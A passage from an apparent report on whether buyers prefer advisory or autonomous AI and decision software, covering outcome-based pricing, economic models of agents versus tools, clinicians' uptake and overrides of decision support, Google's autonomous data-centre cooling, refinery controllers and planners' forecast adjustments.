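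Charging by result leads the buyer to compare the price with wages instead of with the price of other software. Suppose a support worker costs an employer $5,000 a month and handles 1,000 requests, or $5 each. A vendor who sells that worker an advisory tool for $125 a month is competing for the software budget. If the vendor sells an agent that resolves half the requests at $2 each, it collects $1,000 a month, eight times as much. The employer can still be $1,500 a month better off, provided it can cut half the worker's hours or put them to good use. The vendor's fee comes out of what the employer would have spent on wages, and most companies probably spend far more on support staff than on the software those staff use.

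Vendors have a further reason to move away from per-seat pricing. As Frontier explains, automation that reduces how many people use the software can shrink a seat-based bill at renewal. The same automation may increase a usage-based bill because the agent does more. A vendor who sells advice by the seat therefore loses revenue if the advice makes staff productive enough that the customer needs fewer of them.

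Some contracts already tie the price to labor savings. In August 2026, The Information's *How Salesforce Is Overhauling the Way It Charges for AI* reported on a shift from subscriptions toward charging by use and by whether the AI helps the customer's business. Dong Jing summarized that report for a Chinese financial news site in *Salesforce为例，AI改变软件“定价模式”*, writing that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, described custom contracts based on the customer-service costs an agent saves. This is the most direct evidence here that vendors are seeking money that customers budget for labor. But Benioff was speaking to investors, and his description doesn't show how many customers have signed such contracts or which budget they pay from.

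Benioff also described contracts based on the extra revenue that salespeople bring in with the AI's help. An advisory tool could be sold this way, but charging by result requires the buyer and seller to agree on what caused the result. Dong quotes a warning from the payments company Stripe that an increase in sales could come from a marketing campaign, a change in the product or the time of year. When a salesperson makes a sale after hearing the AI's advice, the salesperson's own skill is another possible cause. There is much less to argue about when an agent resolves a request on its own. This probably makes autonomous products easier to sell by result, even when an advisory tool would add just as much value.

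Some vendors charge for a resolved problem only if no human was involved. Under Salesforce's plan, the customer company pays nothing if the person using the agent asks for a human or gives negative feedback, according to the trade site Salesforce Ben. *AI agents are changing how businesses pay for software* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Atlassian, which makes project management software, announced a similar charge for some customer requests that an agent resolves without passing them to a person. These terms make autonomy less risky to try because buyers don't pay for obvious failures, but the vendor also earns nothing when its agent sensibly asks for help.

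Frontier notes that Microsoft said in March 2026 that its customers still preferred to pay per user. A finance department can count employees in advance, but an agent's bill depends on how much work arrives and what the vendor counts as a unit of work. Prices per result may also fall. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to have less pricing power than human ones because companies can copy software almost for free. Agents that perform better with more computing power would be an exception, since their price could rise with the stakes of the task. If competition cuts the price of a resolved request from $2 to 20 cents, buyers will have more reason to replace labor, even though vendors will have less reason to pursue labor budgets.

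### Who gains from autonomy

Autonomous AI may benefit some people in a company at the expense of others. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) uses a mathematical model to work out who gains. In the model, each person can solve some share of work problems. People who know less become workers, who attempt problems and ask for help when stuck. Those who know more become "solvers," who answer the workers' questions, and each question takes some of a solver's time. The model then adds AI that can solve a fixed share of problems. Autonomous AI can do either job, while non-autonomous AI can only answer questions.

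Total output is always higher with autonomous AI in the model, which assumes much more computing power than people can use. If AI may only give advice, some of that power sits idle because there is nobody left to advise. If AI may act, it uses the surplus to solve problems on its own. This reason differs from those in the hospital example. In the model, a failed attempt produces nothing but does no harm, and autonomy raises output even though workers never ignore useful advice.

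The least knowledgeable workers nevertheless do better with AI that can only advise. In one of the paper's sets of numbers, the AI can solve 85% of problems, and answering a question takes half as long as working on a problem. A worker who can't solve any problems alone succeeds 85% of the time with the AI's help. If the AI can only advise, its spare computing power has no other use, so help is free and the worker earns the full 0.85. If the AI can also work alone, the owner of the computing power charges 0.85 for its time, because it could produce that much without the workers. The AI can advise two such workers in that time, so each pays half the charge and keeps 0.425.

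The order reverses for the most knowledgeable people, who benefit more from autonomous AI. An advisory AI can compete with them to provide help but can't take on routine work. An autonomous AI can do that work and bring them only the problems it fails to solve. With the same numbers, each AI worker would need help on 15% of its problems, so one expert could support about 13 AI workers. Ide and Talamàs conclude that governments face a trade-off, because limiting autonomy would reduce both pay inequality and output.

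Some evidence fits the model. Ide and Talamàs cite several studies in which AI assistants helped less skilled workers most, including one of a customer-support center where experienced staff gained little. They also cite a study of American job postings, which found that postings for entry-level office jobs fell after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, while those for executives rose. They take this as a sign that firms see generative AI more as a basic co-worker than as an adviser. This is indirect evidence of what firms want, because postings could have changed for other reasons.

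Companies might lean toward buying autonomous agents because senior staff probably have more influence over purchases than junior staff do, and in the model senior staff are the ones who gain from agents. The entry-level workers who would benefit most from an adviser are unlikely to be choosing the software. The model doesn't include purchasing decisions, so this explanation is an inference from its results.

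### Growth with tools and with agents

Economists have also tried to estimate what advice-only AI would cost a whole economy. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organization RAND, compares two extreme futures between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World," AI only assists people. In "Agent World," it can replace them completely. The two differ most in how they produce goods and services:

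Tool World: output = K^α × (A × L)^(1 − α)

Agent World: output = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1 − α)

K is physical capital, A is the level of technology and L is the number of human workers. N is the number of AI agents, and ω is how much work each does compared with a person. The constant α, set at 0.35, determines how much capital contributes. AI helps researchers improve technology in both worlds, but it adds to the workforce only in Agent World, where N can grow as fast as the economy can pay for more computers.

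Many of the model's quantities are highly uncertain, so Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different values. The economy grew by an average of 5.8% a year with agents and 2.0% with tools, a difference of 3.8 percentage points. By 2045 it was, on average, about 3.6 times larger with agents. A minority of runs with explosive growth raise these averages. The median difference was 2.6 points, and after 20 years an economy growing at the median rate for agents would be only about 1.7 times as large as one growing at the median rate for tools. In about 2% of the simulations, the economy grew faster with tools, by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, because agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

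The direction of the result follows largely from the assumptions. Sytsma calls it unsurprising, because the model limits growth in Tool World by the growth of the human population and removes that limit in Agent World. The tools are also weak because they raise output only by helping researchers. Software that let every accountant do twice as much work would not directly enter the equation. Across the simulations, tools add 0.2 points to annual growth compared with having no AI.

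The assumptions about agents, by contrast, are generous. The simulations assume that each agent does one to ten times as much work as an average person and can substitute perfectly for human workers. Sytsma acknowledges that growth would probably be much lower if human and AI labor turned out to depend on each other. The number of agents that a given amount of computing power can support is the best predictor of the size of the gap. Nobody knows that number, so the simulations vary it a thousandfold. The 3.8 points are best read as a rough ceiling on what agents could add under favorable conditions, and they are little help in estimating what an ordinary company would gain today by choosing an agent over an advisory tool.

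The model also assumes that the agents are safe and do what people want, so the e in the hospital example is effectively zero. To allow for this, Sytsma calculated that the unmodeled benefits of Tool World, such as greater safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP to make up for the growth lost through 2045. The lower figure is for a society that is very averse to risk. That is a modest price for avoiding a catastrophe, if restricting agents would avoid one. But the benefit would go to society as a whole, and a hospital choosing an insulin program has no financial reason to count it unless a law, an insurer or a court makes the risk part of the price.

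## How often clinicians use computer advice

The lower uptake figure in the hospital example, 34.2%, comes from studies of real medical software. Researchers have been building programs that advise doctors since the 1970s. An early one, MYCIN, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested it at Stanford University on ten difficult cases of meningitis. Eight outside specialists rated its prescriptions alongside those of nine human prescribers, without knowing that one of the ten was a computer. The specialists found MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford faculty members among the prescribers.

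MYCIN never entered routine care, and its developers never ran the trial they had planned on the wards, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, so doctors there had no chance to accept or reject it. The developers explain in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that they expected doctors to find the program unacceptable for "mundane reasons." A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer questions for up to an hour. Many of the answers were laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. Most doctors also seemed satisfied with how they chose antibiotics. The developers also decided against the trial because two of the project's medical experts were leaving and the team wanted to move on to new research. MYCIN is therefore weak evidence about what doctors want, though it suggests that giving good advice isn't enough to get a program into use.

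### Uptake in controlled studies

Kouri and colleagues looked for controlled studies published between January 2000 and August 2020 that tested decision support tools clinicians were free to ignore. They found 55 that reported uptake, the share of possible occasions on which clinicians used the tool. These studies included 373,608 patients and had 60 study arms, because five studies tested two tools each. Average uptake was 34.2% (95% confidence interval 23.2% to 47.1%).

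Uptake was 26.1% in studies that measured it by event, 32.9% in those that measured it by patient, and 65.6% in those that measured it by clinician. The last figure counts every clinician who used the tool at least once, so about a third never used the tool they had.

The average is a poor guide to any particular tool. Kouri and colleagues report an I² of 99.9%, which means that chance explains almost none of the variation between study arms. The confidence interval shows the uncertainty about the average, not the range in which most tools fall. They found no significant differences when they grouped the studies by setting, profession, disease or patients' age. Statisticians generally advise against averaging results this varied, but Kouri and colleagues did so mainly to give a rough summary of a question that nobody had reviewed systematically.

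Of 443 studies that otherwise qualified, only 55 (12.4%) reported uptake, and the share barely changed after a reporting guideline called for it in 2011. Kouri and colleagues suspect that researchers are more willing to report high uptake, in which case true uptake is lower than the published figures. The bias could also run the other way, since researchers whose tool failed to improve care have a reason to report that hardly anyone used it.

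These tools are an unusual group in other ways. Their developers helped write 87% of the studies, and three quarters of the studies took place in outpatient settings. Many of the tools were probably new to the people using them, and some may never have become products. The review also deliberately excludes tools that clinicians had to use. A hospital can push uptake close to 100% by making a tool compulsory, but clinicians could still ignore its advice.

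Kouri and colleagues then checked whether any of 52 features of the tools and their introduction were associated with higher uptake. After adjustment for other features, two were. The first was a formal check beforehand that the patient data the tool needed were available and of good quality. The second was that the people introducing the tool had dealt with other obstacles to the change it was meant to bring about. For instance, a reminder to prescribe a drug may do little good if the patient can't afford it.

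When the statistical model's estimates are converted to odds ratios, checking the data was associated with about 3.4 times the odds of use, and removing other obstacles with about 5.2 times. If uptake were 30% without either feature, these multiples would correspond to about 59% and 69%. Both estimates are very imprecise, and either true multiple could be as low as about 1.25. Only seven study arms had dealt with other obstacles. Teams careful enough to include these features may also do other things well, so the features may not have caused the higher uptake.

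No feature of the software or of the content of its advice was a significant predictor. Design may still matter, because the features in the model explained only 39% of the variation and many studies described their tools only briefly. But both significant predictors concern the conditions in which a tool has to work. MYCIN would have failed on the first, because a doctor had to retype data that the hospital already had.

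### Overrides, and how many were right

Many alerts appear unprompted, typically when a doctor orders a drug. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of how clinicians responded to such alerts. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of them, depending on the study. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors checked the overrides against guidelines and the patients' charts, and judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

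The type of alert made a large difference. These ranges come from the individual studies in the review:

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

Clinicians who dismissed an allergy alert were usually right, often because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. For alerts about drug interactions and kidney function, how often they were right varied much more between studies. Some of that variation may be because each research team wrote its own criteria for judging overrides, though within a study, two people judging the same override usually agreed.

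An override rate can be misleading. In a single-hospital study included in the review, Straichman and colleagues found that doctors overrode 96.2% of alerts and that 84.5% of the overrides were appropriate. For every 100 alerts, then, doctors followed about 4, rightly dismissed 81 and wrongly dismissed 15. Most of their decisions were sound, but if they were right to follow those 4, they acted on only about one in five of the alerts that mattered.

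Those figures also give little support for autonomy. A system that automatically acted on every alert would have prevented 15 mistakes, but it would have changed or blocked about 81 prescriptions that the reviewers thought reasonable. Autonomy loses much of the advantage it had in the hospital example when the advice people ignore is mostly bad. A vendor would first have to make the alerts far more accurate, which would probably make the advisory version more useful too.

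A doctor can override an alert and still follow its advice. One of the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding was "will monitor," which may be what the alert recommended. The software counts this as an override because the doctor went ahead with the prescription. Poly and colleagues warn, however, that nobody confirmed the monitoring took place.

Inappropriate overrides can be dangerous. An intensive care study by Wong and colleagues, also in the review, found 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. This suggests that the reviewers were identifying real risks, and that doctors with too many alerts sometimes dismiss important ones too. But the patients may have differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show that following the alerts would have prevented all the extra harm.

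### How much the advice improved care

If clinicians ignore much of the advice, its average effect on patients should be modest. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) combined 122 controlled trials with more than 1.2 million patients. The researchers measured the share of patients who received the care the software recommended, such as a vaccination or a blood test. Decision support raised this share by an average of 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6).

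In the typical comparison group, 39.4% of patients received the recommended care without the software. An increase of 5.8 points brings that to about 45% and closes roughly a tenth of the gap between actual and recommended care. Even when Kwan and colleagues took only the best result from each trial, the average gain was 8.5 points. A quarter of the trials reported gains of at least 10 points, and one reported 62. Trials in children's medicine and trials where few patients had been getting the recommended care beforehand reported much larger gains than others, but these two factors left most of the variation unexplained.

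Effects on health were even smaller, with a median improvement of 0.3 percentage points in the 30 trials that reported results such as whether patients reached a target blood pressure. A small gain can be worthwhile when the recommended care is a vaccine or cancer screening that millions of people need. For care with a weaker link to health, Kwan and colleagues doubt that a small gain justifies the cost and the added frustration for clinicians.

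Low uptake is a natural explanation, because unread advice can't help. Two newer trials fit this explanation. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* (Bosetti, Grant and Catho, 2025) describes the COMPASS trial, which aimed to reduce antibiotic use in hospitals. The trial did not achieve this, and doctors used the software in only a quarter of the admissions where it applied, after an average delay of nearly nine days. In a Tanzanian trial, health workers used a mobile tool called ePOCT+ for about three quarters of the sick children, and antibiotic prescriptions fell without compromising safety. Bosetti and colleagues call uptake low in both trials, although the Tanzanian figure is more than twice Kouri's average.

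Two trials in such different settings can't establish that higher uptake was the reason. Kouri and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to measure how much care improves when uptake rises. They also point out that a tool doctors rarely open could still change what they do, by reminding them of a guideline or teaching them something they later remember. Some advice would achieve little even if everyone followed it.

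### Why clinicians pass over advice

Alert fatigue is the tendency of people to become less responsive as alerts accumulate, especially when the same ones keep returning. *A survey of factors affecting clinician acceptance of clinical decision support* (Sittig, Krall and colleagues, 2006) reports answers from 110 primary care doctors at Kaiser Permanente, an American health care organization. The doctors estimated that they saw 7.6 alerts per half-day, and 61% would have reduced the number. They still rated the advice 3.5 out of 5 for being worth the time it took. Eighty percent were less likely to accept an alert when they were running late, and 84% ran at least 20 minutes late at least some of the time.

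There is limited evidence that alert fatigue explains the small effects on care. Only 19 of the 129 trials that Kwan and colleagues examined mentioned alert fatigue in connection with the tool's design. Among the trials with usable data, those that mentioned it had gains only 1.7 points larger than those that didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kwan and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the advice often doesn't address what the doctor is worried about. A doctor with a very sick patient mainly wants to stop the patient from getting worse, but a pop-up about the approved uses of a powerful antibiotic addresses the long-term risk of resistant bacteria.

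Alerts also interrupt people at the wrong moment. Some of the Kaiser doctors objected to alerts that appeared whenever they opened a patient's chart, or while they were writing up a phone call and the patient wasn't there. Interruptions may still help. In the trials that Kwan and colleagues reviewed, tools that made users respond before continuing had somewhat larger effects, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. A hospital may therefore have to accept some annoyance among staff if it wants them to notice alerts.

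Extra work is another common complaint. *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) covered 67 papers on hospital systems. Clinicians complained about entering data by hand and doing the same work twice, much as MYCIN's developers had feared. Whether a busy doctor opens the program may depend more on how long it seems to take than on the measured time. Doctors in the COMPASS trial said that the software slowed them down, but when researchers timed them on written cases, prescribing with it generally took no longer than the usual way.

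These problems can persist as clinicians gain experience. Newton and colleagues found reports of poor fit with clinicians' routines from soon after launch until two years later. Concerns about inaccurate data rarely appeared until the second half of the first year, when users understood the systems better. In studies done two to five years after launch, clinicians often combined the advice with their own judgment and rejected recommendations that didn't match it. After five years, they had found ways to work around the systems' limitations but still complained of alert fatigue, although changes to the alerts had reduced it in some hospitals. Few of the studies followed one system over time, so some of these differences may come from comparing different systems.

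Clinicians' fear of losing professional autonomy is a harder problem, because a better program won't necessarily solve it. For *What hinders the uptake of computerized decision support systems in hospitals?* (2017), Liberati, Ruggiero and colleagues interviewed 30 doctors, nurses, managers and technical staff at four Italian hospitals, two of which already had decision support. The most serious obstacles were fears that the software would reduce clinicians' autonomy or that someone would use its records against them in a legal dispute. One physician at an orthopedic hospital compared the specialty to a craft, learned partly by watching experts, and couldn't see how the software would help.

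Clinicians who felt more in control of the software complained mostly about technical faults and awkward screens. Liberati and colleagues consider those problems easier to fix because they don't threaten anyone's status. People in the same hospital often held different views, so a manager can't infer much from a few enthusiasts. Thirty interviews can't show how common each attitude is. But if some clinicians refuse advice because they want to keep control, they would presumably object even more to a system that acts without them.

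### Tools based on machine learning

Most of this evidence concerns software that follows rules written by experts. Tools that learn from data might fare better, but researchers have studied their everyday use much less. Thirteen of the 67 papers that Newton and colleagues collected concerned AI-based systems, such as those that predict sepsis or find abnormalities in chest X-rays. The review doesn't separate these from the rest when it describes how acceptance changes, so readers can't tell from it whether clinicians treat them differently.

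Bosetti and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that machine learning tools for antibiotic decisions remained mostly experimental. Developers had tested many of them only on past records, often from the same institution that supplied the training data. Large organizations, including the US Veterans Health Administration and Britain's National Health Service, still used decision support based on experts' rules. Bosetti and colleagues also warn that clinicians may be reluctant to adopt a model that can't show how it reached its conclusion. When MYCIN's developers surveyed doctors in the early 1980s, the doctors already ranked the ability to explain its reasoning as the most important requirement for an advisory program.

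Kwan and colleagues expected even excellent algorithms to have small effects if they reached doctors through the same kind of alert. That prediction is probably too pessimistic about how often doctors would override the alerts. If doctors dismiss most alerts because the alerts are irrelevant, a model that raises fewer false alarms should get more of their attention. The prediction is more plausible for uptake, because a doctor who never opens a program doesn't find out how accurate it is. Better AI could therefore raise acceptance among people who already use a tool while attracting few new users.

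### What low use implies about buyers

Hospitals kept buying systems that contained this kind of advice. According to Kwan and colleagues, fewer than 10% of American hospitals had electronic health records in 2008. By 2015, after the federal government began offering financial incentives, 75% had at least a basic system. Clinicians still overrode most alerts in this period. In a study included in Poly and colleagues' review, Bryant and colleagues found that staff at a teaching hospital dismissed about 95% of drug interaction alerts in June 2013.

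This shows that advisory tools can sell well despite low use, at least when the person who ignores the advice isn't the person who pays for it. But hospitals were buying record systems, partly with subsidies, and the alerts were only one component, so the sales don't show that hospitals wanted the advice. Kwan and colleagues add that hospitals often choose decision support because it is easy to install, without considering whether it suits their problem.

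There are a few hints that some buyers valued the advice itself. In one trial that Kwan and colleagues describe, clinics received a new record system either with or without decision support. Some of those assigned the version without it dropped out because they saw no point in installing a system that couldn't benefit their patients. Kaiser Permanente knew that its doctors ignored many alerts, but it tried to improve the advice after they complained. Partly because of the survey by Sittig and colleagues, it switched off all its reminders about routine preventive care, reviewed the rules behind them, and brought back an improved set several weeks later.

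Kaiser could hardly have chosen an autonomous agent instead. For most decisions in these studies, such as whether to order a test or prescribe a drug, the realistic alternative to advice was probably a doctor's unaided judgment. The closest thing to autonomy was the "hard stop," an alert that blocks an order. Poly and colleagues recommend hard stops for alerts about serious interactions, kidney problems and risks to older patients, and softer warnings for less dangerous matters. A hospital that followed this recommendation would let the software block a small set of dangerous orders and leave the other decisions to its doctors.

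## How often industrial operators and planners use computer advice

Factories, refineries and warehouses often have machines that can take over when staff ignore a computer's advice, whereas hospitals usually had none that could take over from a doctor who ignored an alert. Pumps and valves already respond to electronic commands, and a stock order is a number in a database, so a company can let the computer act instead. Some companies have done this, and at Google the operators themselves asked about it. But plant operators also switch automatic systems off, and many firms still pay planners to correct a computer's forecasts.

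### What became of the first commercial expert systems

In the early and mid-1980s, companies began using expert systems, programs that, like MYCIN, apply rules taken from human specialists. Most of these systems gave advice. *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) used a telephone survey to trace systems listed in a 1987 catalog of commercial applications. By 1992, companies had abandoned most of them or let them fall into disuse, while about a third continued to thrive.

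Gill attributes the lapsed systems' short lives mainly to management problems: users didn't accept some systems, developers left, companies struggled to move from building a system to maintaining it, and priorities changed. Most of the systems had not failed technically or economically. Of the management problems, only user acceptance is specific to advice. A company that let its expert system act alone would no longer have needed users to follow its recommendations, but it would still have needed someone to update the rules.

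The survival rate is hard to interpret without a comparison. Companies also replace ordinary business software, and a third may not be unusually low for programs of that period. The true rate could also be lower, because projects abandoned before 1987 would probably not have appeared in the catalog. Buyers did lose enthusiasm, though. Gill notes that the market reached only about a tenth of the $4 billion that forecasters had predicted.

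A follow-up study, *Expert Systems Usage* (Gill, 1996), compared long-term use of these systems with how each had changed the user's job. The results fit earlier research on job design, which suggests that people are more motivated when a change gives them more sense of control or makes their work less routine. An accurate system could therefore lose its users by taking over the part of the job they liked. The doctors in Liberati's interviews had a similar worry about their autonomy.

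### Google's operators and the cooling system

Google has tried both advice and automatic control for cooling its data centers. Operators adjust equipment such as chillers, pumps and cooling towers as the weather and other conditions change. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks that learned from past sensor readings to predict a site's energy efficiency, and its temperature and pressure over the next hour. The system recommended settings, which operators checked and applied. In a live test, it cut the energy used for cooling by 40%.

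Two years later, Gamble and Gao (2018) announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the AI now controlled the cooling directly at several data centers. They trace the idea to the operators, who said the advice had taught them some better practices, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment, but took too much effort and supervision to carry out. The operators wanted to know whether they could get similar savings without implementing the recommendations by hand.

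The new system reads thousands of sensors and chooses new settings every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If an operator spent two minutes carrying out each set of changes, this would take nearly ten hours a day. Using the system only for advice would mean making fewer changes or employing more people.

The system's autonomy is still bounded. It discards low-confidence actions and checks the rest against limits the operators have set. Equipment at the data center then checks them again. Operators can take back control at any time, which returns the site to its ordinary automatic rules. Google also restricted the system to a narrow range of settings at first, giving up some savings for safety.

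Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% at launch to about 30% over nine months, which they credit to the growing supply of training data. That is plausible, but they compare the data centers with their own past performance, not with the advisory system over the same months. The company's graph labels the figure "trailing twelve-month" performance. If each point averages the previous year, the early points would include months before the launch, and some of the rise would come from those months dropping out of the average.

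The advisory system's 40% is higher than the autonomous system's 30%, but it comes from a test at one data center, while the 30% is an average for a system in regular use at several. The two figures therefore don't show which version saves more energy. The stronger evidence for autonomy is that the operators found the advice too much work to follow. This is Google's own account. Because Google was both the developer and the customer, no outside vendor persuaded it to adopt the system, but it had a strong reason to publicize a success.

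*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later experiment with a much better comparison, though it compared a similar AI system with a conventional automatic controller from the equipment maker Trane, not with advice. The researchers alternated control daily between the two systems for three months each at a university and a commercial complex. They ignored the two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar temperatures and cooling loads. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Its lead grew over time here too, and the researchers suggest that more data, software fixes or autumn weather could explain this. The same explanations could apply to Google's nine months.

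Luo and colleagues also found that autonomy required work that an advisory tool might avoid. A building manager could easily tell when something was wrong but struggled to list every rule in advance. The final system had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on their results. Sometimes the limits conflicted and ruled out every action, so the team had to go back and ask the manager which ones mattered. Someone who carries out a computer's advice can apply this kind of knowledge without writing it down.

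### Why refineries start with advice

An oil refinery may have two layers of software above its basic controls. An optimizer calculates the most profitable operating conditions, and a controller steers the plant toward them. Many of these controllers use model predictive control, which forecasts how the plant will respond to possible adjustments and chooses among them. ExxonMobil's conference abstract *Real-Time Optimization* explains that the company's optimizers use physics-based models of a plant running steadily, which engineers calibrate against real data. The optimizer outputs a list of set points, or targets, for the controller.

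When a person has to enter these set points, the optimizer is advisory, even though the controller below it acts by itself. A refinery can therefore run advisory and autonomous software on the same equipment.

Engineers usually run a new optimizer in advisory mode first because its model is never an exact copy of the plant. The settings that make the most money in the model may make less in reality or push the plant past a limit. A model of steady operation can also be wrong while the plant is adjusting to a new type of crude oil. In advisory mode, operators can reject a bad recommendation, and engineers can use it to correct the model before giving the optimizer control.

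Some people in the industry see little point in stopping at advice. In an interview for Control's *Smart manufacturing for excellence in process plants*, a practitioner says that advisory optimizers "hardly ever provide sustained economic benefits." He says closed-loop optimizers in refineries and petrochemical plants pay for themselves in between less than a month and two years. He works with such systems himself, and plants that close the loop may also have better models and more engineers than those that don't. He adds that lasting success depends on managers who train and keep the staff to maintain the system. Gill found that many expert systems had fallen out of use for lack of this support.

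Automatic control at the lower layer has long been common. An article hosted by Emerson, which sells control systems, cites a worldwide survey by Qin and Badgwell of roughly 2,200 installations of model predictive control. A count of installations doesn't show how much of the time companies left the controllers on.

### Operators who switch the controller off

Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* gives two older figures for how often advanced controllers run. In a survey that Shell reported, they were running 86% of the time on average. In a study of ethylene plants by the consulting firm Solomon, they were running 77% of the time, which is equivalent to being off for twelve weeks a year.

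Both figures are far above the average uptake of 34.2% for clinical decision support, but they measure different things. A controller keeps running until someone turns it off, while a doctor has to choose to open an advisory program each time. Busy or indifferent people therefore count as users of a controller but non-users of advice. Part of the gap probably reflects this difference in defaults rather than how much operators and doctors like their tools.

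Operators usually have the final say over whether a controller runs. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Switching off*, they turn it off when it doesn't work, or doesn't work the way they would like. Sometimes they caused the problem themselves by changing something without realizing it would affect the controller. Control's *APC — Productivity Tool or Shelfware?*, an opinion article, blames the design. It argues that operators rarely understand a large predictive controller, which adjusts everything at once and is either on or off. Older systems had layers, so when one failed, the simpler controls beneath it could still provide much of the benefit.

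Some autonomous controllers can only be turned fully on or off, a disadvantage that the hospital example left out. An operator who distrusts one action may have to turn off the whole controller, whereas a planner who dislikes one recommendation in a hundred can reject it and use the other 99. Vendors can reduce this problem by letting operators take over a single pump or set a tighter limit.

Controllers also deteriorate. Oil & Gas Journal reports that predictive controllers and optimizers commonly lose half their original value within three years, and that companies often start a new project much like the first within five. Some plants abandon a controller because it is too much trouble to maintain. An autonomous system doesn't depend on anyone reading its advice, but it can still go unused for some of the same reasons as Gill's expert systems.

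### Planners who adjust the forecast

Companies that make or sell goods typically use software to forecast demand for each product from past sales, then have planners adjust the forecasts for information the software lacks, such as an upcoming promotion. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) analyzed more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies to find out whether these adjustments help. Their earlier working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives detailed results.

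The three manufacturers in the study adjusted between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. The retailer adjusted 14% in one product group and 8% in the other, but this doesn't mean that its planners trusted the software more. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that the retailer's four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week, or about 6,500 per person. Forecasts that nobody had time to review took effect anyway, so software that was advisory in principle made most of the forecasts by itself.

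Whether an adjustment helped depended largely on its direction. The table shows the average error, meaning the gap between forecast and actual sales as a percentage of actual sales.

| Adjustment | Error before | Error after | Adjusted in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 50.6% |
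| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 20.5% |

Planners seem to have been too optimistic about sales, perhaps because colleagues in marketing were. When manufacturers raised a forecast, the median error fell from 20.2% to 17.6%, so a minority of very large errors must have made the average worse. The retailer's planners also did better than its figures suggest, because they were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage, which is deliberately higher than expected sales.

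Together, the manufacturers' upward and downward adjustments reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that the improvement would have been more than 20 points if the companies had banned upward adjustments, but that figure covers only the forecasts that planners lowered. Averaged over all the forecasts that planners had adjusted, the gain would have been about 9 points.

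Even the modest gain required the pharmaceutical company to hold 17 forecast review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time. Many adjustments were too small to make a useful difference, and Fildes and Goodwin suspect that some planners made them to show they were doing their job. A company could save much of this time by accepting small discrepancies and asking people to review only the cases where they know something important.

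But the planners had good reason to doubt the software. For the retailer, a forecast that repeated the previous week's sales was more accurate on average than the software's forecast, both for products whose forecasts the planners adjusted and for those they left alone. High override rates in a company like this may reflect poor advice. Automating the same forecasts would have removed the planners' corrections along with their mistakes.

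### What overrides do to profit

Most buyers care about profit, which a more accurate forecast doesn't necessarily increase. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) measured profit directly at a car-parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, hurting it for mature and declining products but helping it for products whose sales were still growing. One likely reason is that the tool has little sales history for a new product, while a merchant may know which cars are becoming popular.

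A second experiment had the opposite result. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) studied a spare parts chain where merchants could change the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm. Profitability was 4.92% higher on average than with automation alone.

Merchants overrode the tool's decisions in the 2020 experiment, whereas in the later one they corrected its input data and the algorithm then calculated how much to stock. People may be better at supplying facts the computer lacks than at redoing its calculations. The experiments probably differed in other ways too, so they can't confirm this explanation. But they show that a company can lose money by removing people from a process as well as by giving them too much discretion. To get most of the benefit of both software and merchants, a retailer could let the software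 act alone on mature products and ask merchants about new ones.

Vendors can also learn from overrides what their software is missing. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) examined orders for 19,417 combinations of product and store at five supermarkets. Software recommended what to order, but store managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. The software did not account for the cost of handling goods in the store or the extra sales from keeping shelves full. The managers seem to have improved on its recommendations by considering both.

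The researchers then used the managers' orders to build a new automatic method. It spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had, with similar amounts of stock. The managers were right to override the old software, but their overrides provided the data for a system that needed them less. A vendor with an advisory product can collect this kind of data from every customer, which makes advice a natural first step toward selling an agent.

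### Advice that people follow

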